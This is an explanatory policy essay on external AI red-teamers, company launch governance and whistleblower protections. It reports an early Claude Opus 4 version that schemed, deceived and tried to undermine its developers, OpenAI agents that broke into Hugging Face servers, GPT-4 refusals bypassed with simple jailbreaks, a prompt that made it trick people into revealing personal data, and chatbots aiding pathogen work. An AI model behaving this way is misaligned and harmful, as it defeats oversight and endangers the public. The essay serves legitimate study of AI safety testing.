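At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately and whether its release plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help hold it to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report in advance only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its own contribution to the danger is relatively small given other companies' models.

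Outside reviewers engaged by Anthropic may publish their disagreements and criticise how the company behaved during the review, provided they reveal no confidential information. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusion. A biological danger alone would not trigger the requirement. The trust can also ask for a review, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August that the trust had not done so.

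Timing weakens the reviewers' influence further. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Since the board and the trust normally receive the report after the executives have approved it, the reviewers may be criticising a decision the company has already made. The reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model, though Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

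Google's procedure is harder to follow from the outside. Google DeepMind (2025) said that before general release, "the appropriate corporate governance body" would review the safety case, the argument that safeguards had made the risk acceptable. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), lists what Google weighs in that judgement, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what rival models can do, and how often similar harm has occurred. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

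Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. Expert assessments can contribute to an alert. If Google then concludes that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant, it may change the alert threshold. That could be reasonable if the alert came too early, but an expert whose assessment contributed to it might think the company had relaxed its standard.

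Anthropic has changed a biological threshold too. Its rule for new kinds of weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, according to The Next Web. Since May 2026 it has covered models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic said its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The change is defensible because "significantly help" is vague and the new wording describes a more specific danger. Still, a tester who showed that Claude significantly helped with such work would have had a stronger claim under the old wording.

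### What testers learn about the decision

OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff with regular clearance. Neither company promises similar access to ordinary contracted testers. A biologist who reports a finding has no general right to learn what the company did about it, though the company may well tell them.

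Testers, like everyone else, can read the published explanation. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for a major launch, although it may summarise or redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. For a model above the High level, it also describes the safeguards. Anthropic promises to mark every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to justify each one briefly.

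The company largely decides what a system card includes from outside testing. Ahmad and colleagues say that a developer might publish the testers' backgrounds, the subjects they covered and selected examples that influenced its decisions. Readers may never learn of a finding that the company considered and rejected, because it did not influence those decisions in the same way.

In the summer of 2025, expert opinion informed OpenAI's decisions to launch ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI included its specialists' scores in its overall assessment of both products, and used the exercise to challenge its own claims about novices under realistic conditions. The experts were guessing how someone less skilled would fare, so OpenAI could weigh their scores against other evidence. It rated both products High as a precaution, so the uncertainty led to more safeguards.

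By late 2026, experts had also gained some influence over the thresholds for GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's survey. The panel scores that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 are useful evidence of what the experts thought, but they don't show whether the company fixed the problem behind any particular high score.

A finding reported after launch is less certain to become public. OpenAI accepts reports of possible safety incidents from users, regulators and the press, among others, and investigates those it considers serious. For models covered by European law, it will update its risk report if it has reason to think that the original case for accepting the risk no longer holds. At its six-monthly check, however, it may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Companies now replace their models so often that a late finding could easily concern a model they no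 longer consider important.

### When the old version still answers

A model can remain available after a newer one replaces it. According to The Star's text of the article, when the Times reporters asked about the agricultural threat that Anthropic had blocked, the newer Claude refused but suggested continuing the conversation with a previous version, which answered.

Sanderford's explanation that older models are less likely to provide harmful information makes some sense as the basis for a general policy. Strict filters also block legitimate researchers, and a less capable model may be able to help them at lower risk. Anthropic could put the same questions to both models with the filters off and ask specialists to compare the answers, to check whether the older model is worse at the subject that worried the company. Sanderford did not tell the Times whether Anthropic had done this.

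The case also shows that a company can fix a problem in a new model while still offering an older one that has it. The company might record the finding as resolved because the new model refuses, but a tester concerned about the information itself would want to know whether any available version still supplies it. The same question applies to Google's assurance to the Times about its newest models.

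Company rules focus on new releases, when the company has to decide whether to release a model. Google, for example, repeats its full assessment when a later version has meaningfully greater capabilities that might undermine the case for accepting the risk. Anthropic's risk reports, however, cover every model publicly available on a given date, so they should include the older Claude for as long as Anthropic offers it. But a report on many models may not discuss one particular crop disease.

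### Can companies fix what no expert has flagged?

Taken literally, Esvelt's remark that companies "can't fix" anything an expert hasn't warned them about is too strong. Companies monitor their products, employ their own specialists and build filters that block whole subjects, including questions no tester has asked. Some of the most serious failures also have little to do with biology.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and judge its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have gained access by being hired as a red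 teamer at one of its vendors.

Finding that kind of fault takes an engineer, and nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that a biologist had to point it out. The contractors could not easily have reported it, because someone who gets an unfiltered answer during paid testing has good reason to think the company intended it.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for misuse in everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both good and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger. But it said that similar problems it didn't know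 about were now more likely, and it revised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low."

Anthropic acted much faster when someone outside warned it about a different weakness on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. This route had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving a tip in April. The contractors clearly should not have had the key, so nobody needed to debate whether it was dangerous. A finding like Relman's requires far more judgement and has no fix as simple as switching off a key.

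Esvelt's claim is much stronger for ideas that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous. A company can't write a specific filter for a threat that none of its staff has thought of. Broad filters may catch it by accident, and a model can now search millions of conversations for harmful biology, but the model may miss it too. Anthropic's staff read only transcripts that Claude had flagged, so their review can't show what Claude missed.

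It matters whether companies see the worst examples. Esvelt withheld some of his conversations from publication because he thought they were too dangerous, and the article does not say whether he gave them to the companies. If he did not, by his own reasoning the weaknesses they revealed may still be there.

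## What can a tester do who disagrees with a launch?

Contracted testers have no vote on a launch. A tester who thinks a model isn't ready can only try to persuade the people who decide, or make it harder for them to go ahead. There are roughly six ways to do that, listed from mildest to most drastic.

| Step | What it can achieve | What it costs the tester | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
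| Press the company's team | Specific repairs before launch | Time and some goodwill | Staff who agree there is a problem and have time to fix it |
| Go to senior staff or the board | A delay, or a second look at the evidence | Possibly the contract | Reaching someone senior who understands the model |
| Refuse further work | The company loses a skilled tester and a respected name | Income, access and later influence | How hard the tester is to replace |
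| Brief government | Official pressure, or rules for every company | A possible breach of contract | Officials with the expertise and power to act |
| Publish | Others can check the company's claims | Time, and perhaps future work | Permission, or a public version to test |
| Go to the press | Public pressure on the company | The relationship, and possibly legal trouble | Being able to name the company and support the claim |

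### Pressing the team

A tester can argue with a company's researchers, and METR (2025) described the results of doing so in unusual detail. METR was one of the groups that reviewed OpenAI's retraining experiments on gpt-oss. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR had marked six of the 17 as urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and part of the sixth.

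The sixth was the closest to the launch decision. METR wanted clear criteria for rating a model "High," and OpenAI answered that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI had also limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI took most of METR's advice, but the review gave METR no opening to advise against the launch.

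In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally," and Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. Apollo objected because this version schemed and deceived so often. It had found more strategic deception in it than in any other leading model it had studied. Apollo didn't think the version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it judged that none of the model's attempts to undermine its developers would have been likely to work.

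Anthropic had seen much the same behavior in its own tests. It attributed the results largely to a fault it had not yet fixed, which made the early version far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Most of Apollo's tests included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost." While investigating the fault, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training data that dealt with such harmful instructions. It doubted that this was the whole explanation and made several other changes. It reported that the final model very rarely behaved that way.

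When the card came out, nobody had checked this by running Apollo's own tests on the final model, and Anthropic relied on similar scenarios of its own. A contributor to the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such a warning and then didn't bring Apollo back for the final version. The contributor thought it far worse that other companies didn't admit such risks at all.

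Anthropic did not release the version Apollo objected to, but Apollo can't take much credit for that, since Anthropic already knew about the problem. The more definite gain was that the public could read the objection in Apollo's own words. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was among the news reports that soon repeated it. The case also didn't involve biology, where a tester's warning might have to leave out the evidence. A company can print a warning about deception in full.

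### Going over the team's head

Nathan Labenz, the startup founder who tested GPT-4 in 2022, took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. He described what happened in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), and at greater length on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists him among the testers, but most of the rest depends on his word. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered him publicly, so its side is known only through his account.

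Labenz's company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer and got early access to the model that August. He asked to join the safety testing and worked on it unpaid for two months, about 80 hours a week. The first version did whatever he asked. OpenAI then supplied a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, and he got past the refusals within minutes using very simple methods. When he reported this, he says, OpenAI's staff told him they couldn't reproduce it. When he asked whether the model had to meet any conditions before launch and whether the company had a plan for controlling stronger models, the staff said they couldn't tell him.

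He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because the good would greatly outweigh the bad. But he worried that the next generation might be too dangerous to release if the company's methods of control didn't improve.

Labenz warned the team that he felt obliged to tell someone more senior. A few friends in AI safety advised him to approach the board and put him in touch with a member, who had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. OpenAI's team then removed Labenz from the programme for talking to people outside the company. Another tester had reported him. Labenz believes the tester feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The board member wrote to Labenz that he had reportedly been guilty of "indiscretions" and that the matter would be handled internally by the board member.

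If Labenz remembers the conversation correctly, OpenAI objected to his discussing the model with outsiders, so a tester who went straight to the board might fare better. But he could reach a board member only through the friends he wasn't supposed to talk to. OpenAI's objection was also reasonable up to a point, since the model was secret and he had described its abilities to several people.

In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older, weaker model, and Labenz found its safeguards much better than those he had tested. He had considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but then decided to give the company the benefit of the doubt. He later urged OpenAI to tell its testers more, and says it replied that it had learned from the first round and would do some things differently. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the version OpenAI launched as significantly safer than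 the early one. None of this shows that his complaint caused the changes, which OpenAI may have planned already.

One of his smaller findings had less effect. He had submitted a prompt that made the model try to trick someone into revealing personal information. The prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 for about a year, although he reported it again after each update. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, refused the blatant wording but still complied with a subtler one.

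A board also needs to know what the company is about to do. According to Silicon UK, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Business Insider reported that two later members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that was already available. They were arguing that the launch was minor, which doesn't help a tester who had been counting on the board to review a launch. OpenAI has since given a board committee the power to delay a major release, so a tester now could at least try to take an objection to that committee.

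Labenz told his story only after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He doesn't think he caused the dismissal, and 80,000 Hours noted that nearly everyone involved denied that any particular safety dispute had led to it.

### Refusing further work

A tester can also turn down the next job. The company then loses someone who knows its models, and a well-known name disappears from its next system card. A professor with a salary may lose little besides early access, but a small testing firm with few possible customers could lose much of its income.

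Refusing doesn't withdraw work the tester has already done. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* thanks its testers by name and says that taking part "is not an endorsement" of OpenAI's deployment plans. This disclaimer protects testers from seeming to approve of a launch, but it also lets a company list people who objected without mentioning their objections.

There is no well-known case of a biosecurity tester refusing work over a launch. A refusal that nobody hears about puts little pressure on a company, and it may leave testing of the next model to someone with less experience or fewer doubts. The company would face more pressure if several of the few qualified people refused together and said why, but testers who work confidentially may not know who the others are.

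### Briefing government

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into a government building next to the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) says he was there to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* says the box held ingredients for a biological weapon and that the visit alarmed officials.

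The syndicated Times article in The Star gives Esvelt a larger part in the demonstration. It reports that he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed the box that a colleague took to the meeting. Bloomberg Law implies that the chatbot advised Casagrande. In both versions, the officials saw real materials chosen with a chatbot's help. Nobody had assembled them, so the demonstration was better evidence about finding and buying the ingredients than about making a weapon.

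The meeting got officials' attention. More than a year later, Bloomberg Law ran a headline calling AI-made bioweapons an obsession in Washington. But that attention didn't fix the product. Nearly three years after the meeting, ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus when Times reporters tried a standard jailbreak.

Briefing officials can lead to rules for the whole industry, which arguing with one company's staff cannot. But it is slow and depends on an official who understands the warning and stays in the job long enough to act on it, so a tester could not rely on it when a model is due to launch in two weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild its defences against biological attacks after staff cuts had left it short of experts. It quoted a former White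 House expert who said the administration had "kneecapped" its own ability to make lasting policy. The White House did issue an executive order on AI in early June, but only after a week of changing its mind, according to mattsbiodefense.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the demonstration drew on a confidential test. A contracted tester who wanted to repeat it with a pre-release model would first have to ask a lawyer whether the contract allowed it.

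### Publishing

A tester who publishes a finding lets other specialists examine it and gives the company something specific to answer. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged one of the company's claims poorly supported. It published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and it promised another update if the final wording differed in a way that affected its opinion.

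Anthropic therefore had a reason to improve its argument, and readers could see what had changed between METR's two opinions. But the review came out in May and discussed the risk from a model that the February report already covered. It could more easily improve the company's reasoning about the next model than affect the launch of the one it reviewed.

A company can also limit what a tester publishes about the company's response. In discussing the missing criteria, METR's write-up of the gpt-oss review originally pointed out differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the passage. METR says the edit didn't change its conclusions. But the passage concerned how OpenAI had handled the one urgent recommendation it only partly met, the kind of detail a dissatisfied tester would want to publish.

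### Going to the press

The most drastic protest by people with early access came from artists. On 26 November 2024, while testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, they put their access online so that anyone could use it. OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reproduces their open letter, in which they complained that about 300 artists were doing unpaid testing and giving the company publicity, but did not claim that Sora was dangerous.

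Members of the public made 217 videos in the three hours before OpenAI cut them off. The leak gave them access to the tool, which Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, pointed out was much less damaging than a leak of the model itself. OpenAI paused access for its early users. It told reporters that taking part was voluntary and that it would keep supporting artists with grants and events. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI also rejected the accusations and said artists had to keep details confidential during development.

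Thirteen days later OpenAI released Sora to the public, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024) reported. Quartz noted that two of ChatGPT's paid plans included it. If the protest delayed the launch, the delay was short. The artists got worldwide coverage of their complaint and, by Elwes's account, gave up their access and any place in future OpenAI programmes. OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, but nothing connects the closure to the leak, and Sora was using a lot of computing power for the money it brought in.

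A biologist could not responsibly copy them, because opening a pre-release model to strangers to show that it helps with biological weapons would cause the harm the tester is worried about. The biologist can instead describe the problem to the press in general terms. This protects the public, but a company can dismiss a general description much more easily than 217 videos.

### Where leverage comes from

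Some of a tester's power comes from being hard to replace. Qualified biologists are scarce, so a company that loses one may not find another before its launch date. That gives a biologist far more bargaining power than each of the 300 Sora artists had, because OpenAI could easily spare any one of them.

Companies also want to cite outside tests. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI about its testing, the company named two government institutes along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said they provided "an additional layer of validation for key risks." OpenAI also writes that publishing such work builds trust. An endorsement is more convincing from someone who might have refused it, so a company benefits from having testers who sometimes complain. The company also decides how much of their findings to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it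 reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant."

A tester's reputation matters most when the evidence has to stay secret. Because of his record, Relman could describe his session and be taken seriously without publishing any of the transcript. A graduate student with the same transcript would probably have needed to show it to someone to be believed.

The threat of publicity can also work, even if no one carries it out. Labenz told OpenAI that testers who saw disturbing things and heard nothing about the company's plans might become radicalised, and that it was running an unnecessary risk. He says the company accepted the point. A company has less reason to listen to a tester it expects to stay quiet whatever happens.

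The dispute over ChatGPT's erotic mode shows how these pressures can combine. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. When OpenAI updated its wellbeing advisers on the plan in January, they unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. OpenAI continued with the plan anyway, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, but delayed the launch again in March.

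OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the age-estimation system was wrong about 10% of the time, and that staff also had doubts. Investors' objections may have been decisive. Some asked why OpenAI should risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside."

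These advisers knew what the company intended to launch and objected months ahead. Newspapers reported their objection while the feature was still unreleased. They had no veto either, and their advice alone didn't stop the work. The company followed it once doing so also served its commercial interests. A biologist who objects to the launch of a company's most capable new model can't expect those interests to help, because the company stands to gain enormously from launching it.

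### What weakens it

Labenz asked repeatedly about the launch and learned only that it wasn't imminent and that his version wasn't final. A tester in that position doesn't know how long they have to object or whether the company has already fixed the problem, so a protest is hard to time. The tester can also easily be mistaken, and Labenz later accepted that he had seen only a brief, early part of the work.

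Companies also hire the same testers repeatedly, which gives testers a reason to be agreeable. Labenz wasn't paid, yet he kept quiet for a year, partly because OpenAI featured Waymark on its website and he didn't want to harm the relationship. A biologist who hopes to test the next model faces the same choice more directly, since a company can punish a tester for speaking out by not hiring them again, without giving a reason.

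Scarce expertise protects testers less than it seems to, because a company needs experts but seldom needs a particular one. If it loses a biologist who criticises it, it can use its own staff, another contractor or automated tests. A less thorough evaluation would be worse for the public, but a reader of the system card might not notice the difference. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts. Labenz recalls about 30 testers in his programme and says only half of them were active. He considered himself one of the most active, and OpenAI still removed him.

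Most of these weaknesses exist because testers can't veto a launch. They have to rely on the company caring about what happens if it ignores their warning, and the company can usually judge that better than they can.

### Why companies keep the decision

The companies have a serious argument for keeping the launch decision to themselves. Testers see part of a model for a short time, often in an early version. Apollo's warning was accurate about the version it tested, but that version was missing a set of training data. A permanent veto based on that warning would have blocked a product that, according to Anthropic, no longer had the problem.

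Deciding whether to launch also means weighing the risks against the benefits. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes OpenAI's approach as balancing the risks of deployment against useful applications and what the company can learn from real use. A biologist has no special knowledge of most of these factors. Labenz tried to weigh them all and favoured launching, even though he found GPT-4's controls alarmingly weak.

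Testers can be wrong or unrepresentative too. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of GPT-4 testers favoured people with higher education and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected how they interpreted some risks. If any one tester could block a launch, the most worried tester would always decide, and a company might respond by hiring testers who rarely worry. It is also the company that customers can sue and regulators can fine if the decision turns out badly.

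All this is a good reason not to give a single tester a veto. It is a weaker reason for the secrecy around Labenz, who had asked only whether there were conditions for the launch. It also doesn't justify making the company the only judge of whether its repairs have worked, since it earns money by concluding that they have. Anthropic could have invited Apollo to test the final Claude Opus 4 and still made the launch decision itself.

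### What speaking out could do in April 2026

Relman's client had almost certainly decided about the launch months before the Times published his account. Relman had evidently pressed the team, which added some safeguards. He hasn't said whether he went to anyone more senior, or whether he knew when the product would come out.

Going to the press after a launch could still push a company to fix the product or be more careful with the next one. But Relman couldn't name the company, so customers couldn't avoid the product, and any company he might have meant could ignore the story.

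Esvelt was better placed to get a response because he had used public products that he could name, and all three companies had to account for specific chats. But it isn't clear that the reporting led to any fixes. Google's newest models may already have been refusing the more serious requests before the newspaper contacted the company, and Anthropic had adjusted its agricultural filter before the reporters checked it. The models he used had also launched long before the reporting.

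The article may have had more effect on later launches. A company choosing testers after April 2026 knows that a respected scientist who has signed a confidentiality agreement may still describe a session to a national newspaper. The company could take warnings more seriously and tell testers what it did about them, or it could write a stricter contract.

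## What protects a tester who speaks out?

A tester who takes a warning outside the company may lose the next contract, or face a claim for breaking the current one. Whistleblower laws limit how a company can respond, but most American ones are designed for employees. A biologist who invoices for a few evenings of chatbot testing is usually an independent contractor, so these laws may not apply even if the warning is well-founded.

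### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main whistleblower protections apply to a "covered employee," meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Contracted testers do similar work but aren't employees. California's general whistleblower law also excludes contractors, according to LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. A professor hired for a short project would have little chance.

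Covered employees may report violations of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. The law lists expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon as one cause, but excludes information that people can find in much the same form somewhere other than an AI model. If an employee had reported such a chat, a company could therefore argue against them in court that the information was already public, as Google told the Times.

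The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but LawAI worries that the high threshold for harm will still discourage reports. Read literally, that threshold seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths.

SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. It does not protect giving the same information to a newspaper. A company can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

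Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and normally share the reports with their directors every quarter. Contracted testers have no right to these protections.

SB 53 requires a state office to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public, including contractors. But the term mostly covers harm that has already happened, so a dangerous answer in a test before launch would not normally qualify. The law also doesn't protect outsiders from retaliation for reporting such an answer.

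### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees, as well as "an independent contractor, including a former independent contractor." It defines the employer as whoever pays that person for the work, so a paid biologist would qualify, but Labenz, who tested GPT-4 without pay, probably would not.

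The bill may also fail to protect people who work for outside testing organisations. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from two nonprofits, points out that these researchers have a contract with their own organisation, not with the AI company. It argues that the bill should cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. A law on corporate fraud had a similar gap. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many of them because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress later changed the law.

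Covered people could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to the public. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Gitau and colleagues want to remove the words about an appropriate response, because a company could cite almost anything it had done as one. Relman's client, for example, could have cited the safeguards it added after his test. A whistleblower's reasonable belief that the response was inadequate might be enough for protection, but courts could take years to settle that.

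The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and responsible people within the company, but not to the press. Gitau and colleagues suggest also protecting people who go public when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Nobody could sign away their rights under the bill, so a non-disclosure agreement would not prevent a protected report.

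In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Congress then became less receptive. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so contractors could gain protection soon if the final text includes the amendment.

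Some American laws already cover contractors. New York's general whistleblower law includes independent contractors who work for a business and aren't employers themselves. It protects them when they tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but only if New York law applies to their work. A 2016 federal law gives contractors and consultants immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That law doesn't stop the company from ending their contracts.

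### European law

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people. It applies to employees, self-employed people, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers, if they learned of the wrongdoing through their work. Since 2 August 2026, it has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

These protections apply only if a tester has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law. It isn't enough that a model seems dangerous. However, the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable general-purpose models, so a tester who reasonably believed that a company had ignored a biological danger could report that as a breach. It would be harder to make a case like Relman's, in which the company acted but the tester thought it had done too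 little.

Testers can report to the company or go straight to the authorities. The directive also protects going to the press, but only in some circumstances. One is that the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, usually within three months. Another is that the tester has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. A confidentiality agreement can't make testers liable for a disclosure that is necessary to reveal a breach.

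The directive works through the national laws of EU countries. An American biologist working from home for a Californian company may not be able to use it, even if the company sells the model in Europe.

### Three people with the same finding

Suppose a consultant under a non-disclosure agreement, an academic with an ordinary account, and a company employee each find that a chatbot gives useful help in planning a biological attack.

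| Person | SB 53 | Federal bill, as introduced | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | Not covered as a contractor | Would be covered if paid by the company | Covered if an EU country's law applies |
| Academic | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful, with no working relationship with the company |
| Employee | Covered, most fully if responsible for safety risks | Would be covered | Covered if an EU country's law applies |

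In California, the consultant has the weakest position because they have signed the confidentiality agreement but don't have the employee's right to take the finding to the attorney general. Before going to an official, they should ask a lawyer whether another law protects them. Giving the transcript to a newspaper would be even riskier than going to an official.

The employee can safely tell the authorities much more than the consultant can, but SB 53 would give the employee no more protection than it gives the consultant for sending the transcript to a reporter.

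The academic has no confidentiality agreement to break by talking to the press about a public chatbot, but the company can close their account.

### Account bans and the safe-harbour proposal

Testing a chatbot's safeguards often means trying to get past them, and companies' usage rules generally forbid that. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and four colleagues, found that the rules did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security. Researchers who tried risked losing their accounts or being sued. The brief also reports that companies often obstruct safety research through their terms of service or by suspending people who report flaws.

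*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith and disclose problems responsibly, and not to close their accounts. Independent organisations such as universities could help decide who qualified, and researchers could appeal if they lost access. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections, including some from the US Justice Department.

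The paper examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research. The 2025 brief repeated that finding. OpenAI has since adopted narrower measures, such as its biology bounties and permission to publish independent tests of released models, but neither is a general promise to leave good-faith researchers' accounts open.

A safe harbour is harder to design for biology than for most subjects. A virologist testing a filter and someone planning an attack may type the same question, and the company has good reason to ban the attacker quickly. If it spared everyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers would make the same claim. Checking researchers in advance would help, but a company that did the checking itself could exclude its critics, so it would be better for an independent organisation to do it.

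### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

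Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had accessed an executive's email. Wang said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and denied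 leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

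Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right. The three may have been covered employees under SB 53, but the law doesn't list METR as a recipient of protected reports. If OpenAI dismissed someone only for sharing information with METR, SB 53 might not help them. They would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI really dismissed them for a protected warning to a manager.

Sayidali and colleagues describe another disputed dismissal at OpenAI. In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues note that retaliation is very hard to prove in such cases.

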